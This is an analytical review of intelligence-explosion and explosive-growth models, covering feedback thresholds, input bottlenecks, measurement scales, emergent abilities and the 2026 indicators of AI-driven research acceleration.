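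Generation time is the time needed for one trip round the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord replaces smooth growth with separate rounds. If an AI system starts with a capability of 2 and each six-month round squares it, capability goes to 4, 16 and 256, and reaches about 2 × 10¹⁹ after three years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but there is no singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

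Now suppose each round adds only 1 to capability but takes half as long as the round before. The rounds last six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into a year, so capability reaches infinity at the end of it.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability grows without limit. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. If the nth generation lasts 1/n years, the total time has no upper limit, so there is no singularity however much each generation achieves. If it lasts 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many generations fit into about a century.

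This distinction is sharp, but it is a very poor guide to speed, as putting numbers into one of Ord's own comparisons shows. In one process, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years, without a singularity. In the other, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n. That process does have a singularity, but after two years its capability has only risen from 1 to about 3. The first process is much more worrying for anyone concerned about rapid progress.

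Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains from redesigning it would probably run out quickly.

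If each generation takes some minimum time, capability never reaches a singularity but settles into exponential growth, at a faster rate than it started with. Suppose that every round doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later round is 10 percent shorter. Without a minimum, the singularity comes after 60 months. If no round can take less than two months, the minimum takes effect after about 41 months, when capability has risen 2,000-fold, and capability then doubles every two months. If the minimum is a week, it takes effect only after a two-billion-fold rise.

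Li and colleagues get a similar result from a continuous equation. In their model, software improves the research workforce only after a fixed delay D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software that exists now:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) A(t−D)^λ

Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay D, however short, rules out a singularity. Over any period of length D, the workforce depends only on software that existed when the period began, so the workforce is finite throughout the period and A is finite at the end of it. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

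Growth is still extremely fast with a delay. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software would go from a thousand times as efficient as today's to a million times in about six months, and to a trillion times in about six more.

The 6.4 months is a long-run figure, and the early stages are slower. A numerical solution can use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as before, with software growing at a rate of 0.154 a month at the start and a constant workforce for the first three months. Software then improves 11-fold by month 17, when the version without a delay has reached infinity. It improves about 50-fold after two years and nearly 5,000-fold after three. By then it is doubling every five or six weeks, compared with every four and a half months at the start.

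The delay does not move the threshold from r = 1. Li and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover a research process with a second, immediate feedback loop. Ord adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without the curve changing shape. For example, if automation made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Inputs that cannot replace each other

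A delay slows the feedback loop, but a shortage of some other input can stop the acceleration altogether. How serious a shortage is depends on how easily people can substitute other inputs for the scarce one. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) treats this substitutability as the key question for the whole hypothesis.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily companies can replace labor with computing power. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more computing power per worker. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

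Suppose that research effort F depends equally on compute K and researchers L:

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula, which here is √(KL). The table keeps compute at 1 and increases only the number of researchers.

| Researchers (L) | Effort, σ = 0.5 | Effort, σ = 0.9 | Effort, σ = 1 | Effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
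| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 512 | infinite | infinite |

With σ = 0.5, a million researchers achieve little more than ten do, because they are all waiting for the same computers. If compute grows by 5 percent a year and the number of researchers by 50 percent, research effort eventually grows by about 5 percent a year.

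But the ceiling can be high even when σ is below 1. In the column for σ = 0.9, it is 512 times the starting level, so an acceleration would change a great deal before reaching it.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to an economy made up of many tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3 between them. They call the tasks weak links, because total output depends most on the task that is in shortest supply. Suppose that machines became infinitely productive at everything software does today, which accounts for about 2 percent of American output. The gain would be

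(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of output affected. This comes to less than 1 percent. Making machines infinitely productive at half of all paid work, or a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ = 0.75, the same change would more than triple output, so a great deal depends on the elasticity. The calculation also holds the rest of the economy constant. People who lost their jobs to the machines could move into the remaining work, and output would then rise by more.

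Jones and Tonetti report that in a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, bottlenecks could hold growth back, but growth could also explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Jones and Tonetti also let new ideas speed up automation, and they fit their model to American data. According to their figures, people's share of tasks in private business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023.

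Their economy has a threshold much like the one in automated research. A number Φ measures the strength of all the feedback, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1 and population grows at a rate n, growth eventually settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

When the model is fitted to private business as a whole, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, the long-run growth rate is then 19 percent a year. But growth approaches that rate so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In one variant, 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, while in another, machines eventually do everything. The two variants give almost identical results for 75 years, so in this version, whether the last few tasks are automated barely affects growth in the lifetimes of most people now alive.

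In a second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Φ is then 2.06, far above the threshold, and growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Even with such strong feedback, income takes roughly forty years to become infinite, reaching that point around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This version is an extreme case, since its initial growth rate is 4.2 percent, about double the actual rate.

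These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". The contrast between the two versions is probably more reliable than any of the dates. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the same weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to break just one, such as the financial system, could do enormous damage.

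### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a more dramatic conclusion in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, partly because they assume an elasticity of 1. They calculate that automating 13 percent of tasks throughout the economy would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. They acknowledge that these figures leave out bottlenecks, as does their six-year simulation. With an elasticity below 1, each additional AI worker would contribute less than the last, and AI-driven growth would fade.

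Davidson and colleagues reply that the set of bottleneck tasks can shrink, and that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

The reply is easiest to follow for research, with σ = 0.5. Suppose AI workers are so plentiful that only the tasks reserved for people limit research. If those tasks make up a share s of the total, the same people can spend more time on each one as s falls, and research effort is proportional to 1/s². Research effort stops growing if s gets stuck at 5 percent, but it quadruples every year if s halves every year, even with no new hires.

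*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of AI research, in which each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the human share by a fixed percentage. With σ = 0.5 and the same λ and β as before, growth accelerates only if each doubling of software quality cuts the human share by at least 22 percent. If people started with half the tasks, their share would have to fall to about 4 percent by the time software was a thousand times better.

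Davidson and colleagues are right that bottlenecks do not rule out an explosion. But their reply replaces one demanding condition with another, because machines have to keep taking over the last few tasks at a steady rate, and those tasks are presumably the hardest. In the economy as a whole, the share of tasks done by people has taken about forty years to halve. AI research is likely to be much easier to automate than most work, but no one has measured how quickly the share done by people is shrinking.

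### Compute for experiments

Even if machines did every task in AI research, they would still need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Below, γ is the weight of compute in research effort (½ in the earlier example).

| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
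|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The condition in the top row is the familiar r > 1. In the middle row, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 meet the condition only if γ is below 0.28. The bottom row would allow an explosion even without automation, and Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

They then tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to wages. The companies increased their compute per employee by more than relative prices changed, which implies an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing smaller or more careful experiments.

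The answer changes if researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones. Those models have grown so quickly that an experiment on that scale has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could afford, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

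The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of their second regression, so the estimated elasticity depends almost entirely on changes in the number of employees. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong, and they do not choose between the two.

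A better test would compare what researchers learn from small experiments with what they learn from large ones. If a small experiment always yields the same fraction of the information a large one does, the condition for an explosion stays the same. But if AI gets steadily better at predicting large results from small experiments, researchers can run a growing number of useful tests on the same chips, and the bottleneck could keep easing.

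Cunningham and colleagues allow for these shortages to develop over time. Including compute and data in their model leaves its threshold in place, but scarcity weakens the link between more capable AI and faster research. A self-sustaining loop could therefore drop back below the threshold as the number of AI researchers outgrew the supply of chips.

### How many researchers can work at once

More chips would not remove every limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. This would fail however many engineers worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

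The usual equation allows for some duplication of work, but it still implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell thinks this is implausible. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. His example of such technology is software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. Training runs also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten this sequence.

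The outcome depends on how quickly this limit rises as technology improves. Suppose the limit already holds research back and the other numbers are the same as before. If each doubling of software also doubles the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once, the equation still reaches infinity after 17 months. If that number rises by 80 percent with each doubling, it takes about 37 months. At 65 percent, progress is exponential, with a constant growth rate, and below 65 percent the growth rate falls over time.

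So r could be well above 1 in the historical data and still not lead to an explosion. According to Trammell, a lack of researchers was usually the more important constraint in the past, so the data contain little information about the limit. He gives no estimate of how fast the limit rises, because almost nobody has studied it. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and record when extra agents stop helping.

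Trammell expects automation to speed up research greatly even if this limit prevents an explosion. AI agents can share code and results without years of training, so replacing human teams with them might suddenly raise the limit by a large amount. The agents might also become more intelligent individually, or be made to think more differently from one another than today's copies do, and neither improvement requires more researchers.

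### How high the ceiling is

Any real technology presumably has a best possible version. The simplest way to represent this is to multiply the growth equation by a term that falls to zero at a ceiling Z:

dA/dt = g A^(1+ε) (1 − A/Z)

While A is far below Z, the extra term is close to 1 and growth looks hyperbolic. As A approaches Z, the term cancels the acceleration and A levels off, so growth follows an S-curve instead of reaching a singularity. The table uses ε = 0.39 and g = 0.154 a month, starting from A = 1. Its last column gives the time A would take to reach half the ceiling if its growth rate stayed at 0.154 a month.

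| Ceiling (Z) | Fastest growth, as a multiple of g | Months to half the ceiling | Months at a constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 14 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 16 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 17 | 85 |

The feedback is equally strong in every row, with r at about 1.39. With a ceiling of 10, however, nobody would notice an acceleration. With a ceiling of a million, software improves almost a hundred times as fast as at the start and nearly six years of progress arrive early, so the curve's eventual levelling off matters very little to anyone affected.

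Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Progress could stop well below that level, at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or when suitable training data runs out. It could also stop because of some weakness in the AI system that started the intelligence explosion. Two explosions could then end at very different levels, and neither would have to come close to perfect intelligence.

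The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth can last long enough to matter. According to an online summary of his paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", he disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within months or years. He thinks this extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and considers it unlikely unless stronger evidence appears. He also argues that innovations become harder to find once researchers have found the easiest ones, citing Moore's Law as an example.

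The point about low-hanging fruit is correct, but the models already include it as β and still allow an explosion. Moore's Law is a particularly weak example for Thorstad because chips are one of the most favourable cases for a feedback loop. On Jones's figures, each doubling of chip density needed only about 14 percent more research effort than the last. A stronger objection is that the difficulty of research will rise faster in future than it has so far, which historical estimates of β can't rule out.

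Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. If the ceiling were low, crossing the threshold would not make AI many times more intelligent than any human, so his opponents need evidence about the ceiling as well as about r. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite him in a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect that frictions in finite systems will usually produce an S-curve long before a singularity. But they say that nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow automated AI research, and that they can't rule out continued acceleration over the next few years. Their uncertainty seems justified, and it counts equally against confident scepticism and confident forecasts of an explosion.

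Genewein and colleagues also raise the possibility that capability rises by only a fixed amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor. Effective compute combines hardware with software efficiency, and they estimate that it currently grows about tenfold a year. If so, the 370-fold improvement in software that Chan and colleagues' numbers imply over 17 months would add as much capability as two and a half years of the present trend. That would be a substantial speed-up, but much less than the efficiency figures suggest.

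## What is measured, and whether a transition can be seen coming

The answer to whether technological progress will jump, or has begun to accelerate, can depend on the scale used to measure it. For example, a 370-fold improvement in software may be an explosion on one scale and two and a half years of ordinary progress on another.

### The same progress on different scales

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess as an example. Chess players usually express strength as an Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, ignoring draws. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, its odds of winning rise from even to ten to one in eight years.

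| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The progress of chess programs is linear when measured by rating, exponential when measured by the odds of winning, and nearly over after eight years when measured by games won. Ord complains about papers that contrast the "only linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, though it could equally be called exponential.

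A change of scale can even remove a singularity. Suppose a measure of technology follows A = 1/(1 − t/50), which starts out growing at 2 percent a year and reaches infinity after 50 years. A second measure, B = e^(1 − 1/A), rises whenever A does, so both put every state of technology in the same order. But B starts at 1, grows at a steady 2 percent a year, and reaches its maximum of about 2.7 when A becomes infinite.

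Taking the logarithm of A would not have this effect, because log A has no upper limit and also becomes infinite after 50 years. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot create or remove a singularity.

The properties that define a bifurcation stay the same under many changes of measurement scale. Suppose that dx/dt = f(x, a), and that y is a smooth function of x whose slope is always positive. Every steady state in x then corresponds to one in y with the same stability, and steady states appear or vanish at the same value of a. Small disturbances die away at the same rate, because close to a steady state the new scale only multiplies them by a constant. However, the size of a jump, the date of fastest change and the direction in which the curve bends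 all depend on the scale.

A steady growth rate is less robust to a change of measure than a steady level. If A grows by a constant percentage, so does A², but log A does not. The growth models with thresholds in β or r therefore require a particular measure of technology or a power of it. Squaring the measure doubles the growth rate and halves the excess exponent ε, which leaves the date of the singularity unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength they assign to each link in the AI research loop depends on how they scale capability, but the product of these strengths does not.

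METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Ord compares it to the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. Suppose a system fails at random while it works, and its developers cut the failure rate by the same amount every year.

| Year | Failures per 100 hours | Success on a one-hour task | Time horizon (hours) |
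|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% | 6.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 92% | 8.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 94% | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 96% | 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The horizon follows a hyperbola to infinity, while success on one-hour tasks rises by only about two points a year. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that disappears on a better scale. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the benchmark, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. An accelerating horizon is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop unless other measures also accelerate.

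### Emergent abilities in language models

The best-known dispute over whether a jump is in the system or in the scale used to measure it began with a 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On several tasks, including arithmetic, models did no better than chance until their training compute reached a certain level, and then improved quickly. Wei and colleagues compared this to a phase transition.

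Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead scored arithmetic by how many corrections each answer needed, OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

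For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1 percent at p = 0.5, 3 percent at 0.7, 35 percent at 0.9 and 90 percent at 0.99. On a 100-question test, a model with p = 0.5 would most likely score zero and seem to have no ability at all.

This is not a phase transition. In a phase transition, the change gets sharper around a fixed critical point as the system gets larger. Here, the per-digit accuracy p at which a model gets half its answers right moves towards 1 as the answers get longer, from 0.933 for ten-digit answers to 0.993 for hundred-digit answers.

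The strict score does reflect practical needs, though. Someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. A smooth improvement in p can therefore have an abrupt practical effect. To predict it, a forecaster would have to know which quantity improves smoothly and how many steps the task requires.

Later studies found jumps that the choice of score does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than chance until their prediction error in training fell below a certain value, even with continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that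 had learned the skill and one that had not, and the share of successful runs changed smoothly with size. A company that trains one model at each size would see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck.

Measures of overall capability look smoother. Cunningham and colleagues observed in September 2026 that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. That does not settle the dispute, because an average over many tasks can rise smoothly even if each task has its own sharp threshold. Most plausibly, some individual skills appear abruptly but overall capability does not. Either way, emergent abilities are weak evidence of a change of regime, since they concern what models of a given size can do and involve no feedback from capability to the speed of research.

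### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress allows comparison between trends in different units, but the result still depends on whether the analyst assumes linear or exponential growth. Suppose a yearly series runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 64. The last figure is two years early if the earlier trend was exponential, but 13 years early if the analyst extends the latest yearly gain of 4 in a straight line.

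Three of the ten events worth more than a century of progress were very large structures: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. Four were ways of crossing the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile. The other three were nuclear weapons, a ceramic superconductor from 1987, and the Paris Gun of 1918, whose shells went higher than any earlier man-made object.

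The Atlantic crossings resemble the ten-digit sums. A cable that reaches nine-tenths of the way across carries no messages, so years of improvement in cable-making don't shorten the time a message takes until a cable spans the whole ocean, when the time drops suddenly. The size of the largest structures jumped because somebody decided to pay for a much bigger one. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor are better examples of a sudden advance in the technology itself, and both came from new physics.

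None of the ten events required a technology that was improving itself. The survey is a rough guide to how often the level of a technology jumps, but its estimate is probably too high because AI Impacts included trends that people had suggested as likely places to find jumps. Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress, which is the survey's most relevant finding for a change of regime. A jump may therefore be a reason to distrust the old trend.

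### Critical slowing down

Some bifurcations give a warning that does not depend on how the state variable is scaled. Near a saddle-node, the warning is that the recovery rate κ falls towards zero. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed evidence for this critical slowing down in fields from ecology to climate science.

Ordinary random shocks constantly disturb the system, so researchers can observe its recovery without disturbing it deliberately. When recovery is slow, each observation resembles the last, and new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded. If the shocks have a constant size and the system recovers at rate κ, the correlation between observations one time unit apart is e^(−κ), and the variance is proportional to 1/κ.

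| Recovery rate (κ) | Correlation with the previous observation | Variance, relative to κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |

Correlation is a safer signal than variance, because variance also rises if the shocks get bigger or if the scale stretches as the system moves along it. Both signals need long records. If an economy takes about ten years to recover from a shock, a century of data still leaves a standard error of about 45 percent on the variance.

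Many thresholds in growth models would give no such warning.

| Threshold | Does recovery slow down beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Two steady states merge (saddle-node) | Yes, to zero |
| A technique spreads only by imitation (transcritical) | Yes, to zero, although no jump follows |
| The same, with independent discovery at h = 0.01 | Partly: κ falls to 0.2 and then rises again |
| Schooling becomes worthwhile in Galor and Weil's model | No, because the schooling curve has a kink |
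| Explosive growth at β = 0 | No |
| A chance run of shocks | No |

There is even less to observe in a model that follows a hyperbola or the adjacent-possible equation without losses, because its growth never settles into a steady state that could be disturbed.

Whether a transition in automated research can be seen coming depends on what happens to growth in the meantime. In Burtsev's model, a small lead in capability shrinks below the threshold and grows above it, and its growth rate passes smoothly through zero at the threshold. If software keeps growing at 0.154 a month, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and no delay, a lead shrinks to about a third of its size in one year at a reproduction number of 0.5, five years at 0.9 and 18 years at 0.97. This slower decay near the threshold is called critical slowing down, but measuring it there would take decades of unchanged conditions, and the machines'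 share of research can change within months.

If growth had time to settle at its steady rate, even this warning would disappear. The steady rate rises near the threshold just enough to offset the weaker damping, so a lead would keep fading at a rate well above zero. Two models with the same threshold can therefore differ in whether they produce any warning before it.

Researchers often test early-warning signals on lakes, reefs or climates already known to have changed abruptly, which makes the signals look more dependable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching any bifurcation but sometimes collapsed by chance. Among the runs that collapsed, the usual statistics gave false warnings more often than they should have. A system that collapses by chance has usually had a run of shocks in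 one direction, which can easily resemble rising correlation and variance.

Studies of the Industrial Revolution can make the same mistake. An economist who searches English records before 1800 for slow recovery from shocks has chosen England because it industrialised. Finding slow recovery there would mean little unless the economist also knew how often it appeared in economies that stayed poor.

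### How soon an ideal observer would know

A more direct approach is to watch whether progress is speeding up. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer under nearly perfect conditions could tell. Their model treats progress as a series of separate ideas. Consider two cases in which each idea improves the software by the same percentage. In the first, ideas arrive at a constant average rate, so progress is exponential. In the second, each idea makes the next one arrive slightly sooner, and progress leads to a singularity.

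The observer sees every idea and knows both the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. After a fixed number of ideas, they decide once whether the acceleration exists, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The results below use ε = 0.39 and the same starting rate as before.

| Each idea improves software by | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Speed of progress by then, relative to the start | Average months left |
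|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3.0 times | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 |

An observer gets much more warning when ideas are small, because many of them can be observed while progress is still fairly slow. When every idea doubles capability, the observer needs to see only nine, but by then progress is already eleven times as fast as at the start. The time left varies by chance, but in 90 percent of cases it is between 9.4 and 10.8 months when each idea raises capability by 1 percent, and between 0.85 and 2.8 months when each doubles it.

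The evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of ideas, because each new idea adds an observation and pushes the two cases further apart. Detecting an acceleration half as strong therefore takes only about 1.6 times as many ideas. With ε = 0.1 and 1 percent ideas, Li and colleagues' approximate formula gives about 320 ideas and a decision after 18 months. Nearly four years would then remain, so weak feedback is harder to detect but leaves more time.

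Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. For 1 percent ideas, that would delay the decision to about nine months and leave seven and a half months. An observer who also did not know when the acceleration began, and checked the data monthly, would need stricter rules to avoid false alarms. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

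It is also unclear what counts as an idea. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. Someone using these to test for acceleration could reasonably count 722, 719 or 372 ideas, or only the few that turn out to affect later work.

Someone who knew that progress was accelerating still could not tell when the singularity would come. Li and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the time left shrinks only in proportion to the time left. With doubling-sized ideas, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needed a year to prepare and wanted a 95 percent chance of finishing in time would have to start while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months.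 The calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these assumptions the government would already be too late.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in national accounts, where changes appear much later than in an AI laboratory but the data go back decades. He defined a singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year. He derived six tests from a model in which this happens if computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough. The results below are for the United States and come from a 2017 draft.

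| Sign of an approaching singularity | Found? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Unclear | The elasticity of substitution is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | It has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 |
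| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Intellectual property grew strongly, though the share of computers fell recently |
| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | No | There is no broad acceleration |

The last test guards against bad measurement. If statisticians were missing large improvements in computers and software, the gains should still appear as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use them.

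Nordhaus also used the two positive tests to estimate how far away a singularity would be. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital, also at its recent pace, would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Futurism described an earlier version of the paper, in which two of seven tests were positive. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021.

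The tests are sensible, but the dates are weak because they assume that slow trends continue in a straight line. Nordhaus's own model doesn't behave that way. In one simulation, the productivity of information capital improves by 10 percent a year, and growth takes about 70 years to go off the chart. Weak test results in the early decades would fit that path. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* treats the tests as some evidence against a singularity soon. On economic evidence alone, the commenter would put the chance by 2100 below 50 percent, but still sees a meaningful chance of an early one.

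Nordhaus tests for machines replacing labour throughout the economy, so his tests could miss an acceleration confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is evidence against a general take-off so far, but not against a feedback loop inside a few companies.

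Nordhaus hoped that his tests would let economists keep a running score. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now does this, with fixed rules for grading the evidence on each indicator and a record of how the grades change. The Lab also expects interest rates to rise greatly during a transition. Like Nordhaus's tests, the indicators can have other explanations, and the Lab warns that they do not necessarily prove that explosive growth is imminent.

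Investment might give an earlier signal, because companies must spend before they profit. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. This is an estimate of what investors must believe, and they could be wrong. Even if they are right, a one-time gain of that size would not require a feedback loop.

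### What the 2026 indicators can and cannot show

A capability index records the combined effect of better algorithms, more computing power, more staff and help from AI, so a fast rise does not show that the feedback loop has passed its threshold.

METR found that progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast. With 1 percent ideas, Li and colleagues' ideal observer could detect a coming singularity when progress was only 1.7 times as fast as at the start. But that observer chooses only between constant and continually accelerating progress. METR's comparison of average speeds cannot rule out a third possibility, a single step up to a new constant rate.

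Accelerating growth would not prove that a singularity was coming. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every date.

Developers' own figures come closer to measuring the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list several:

- In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
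- Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the gain at roughly four times.
- The amount of code that engineers added to finished projects each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

OpenAI, according to Li and colleagues, counted 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work by mid-August 2026.

All of these suggest that AI is doing much more of the work. But code and agents' working time measure activity, which can grow without a matching rise in discoveries. OpenAI notes that more computing power contributed to the increase and that people still steer the research.

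A large productivity gain also doesn't imply a strong loop. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research today, compared with having no AI, and that a model ten index points better would also double it. The better model adds nothing to the speed of research, so the loop has no strength. The loop's strength depends on how much each further improvement in capability speeds up research, which a survey about current tools doesn't measure.

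Experiments could measure it more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials of how much extra capability raises productivity. To find out whether chips are a bottleneck, companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, or more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

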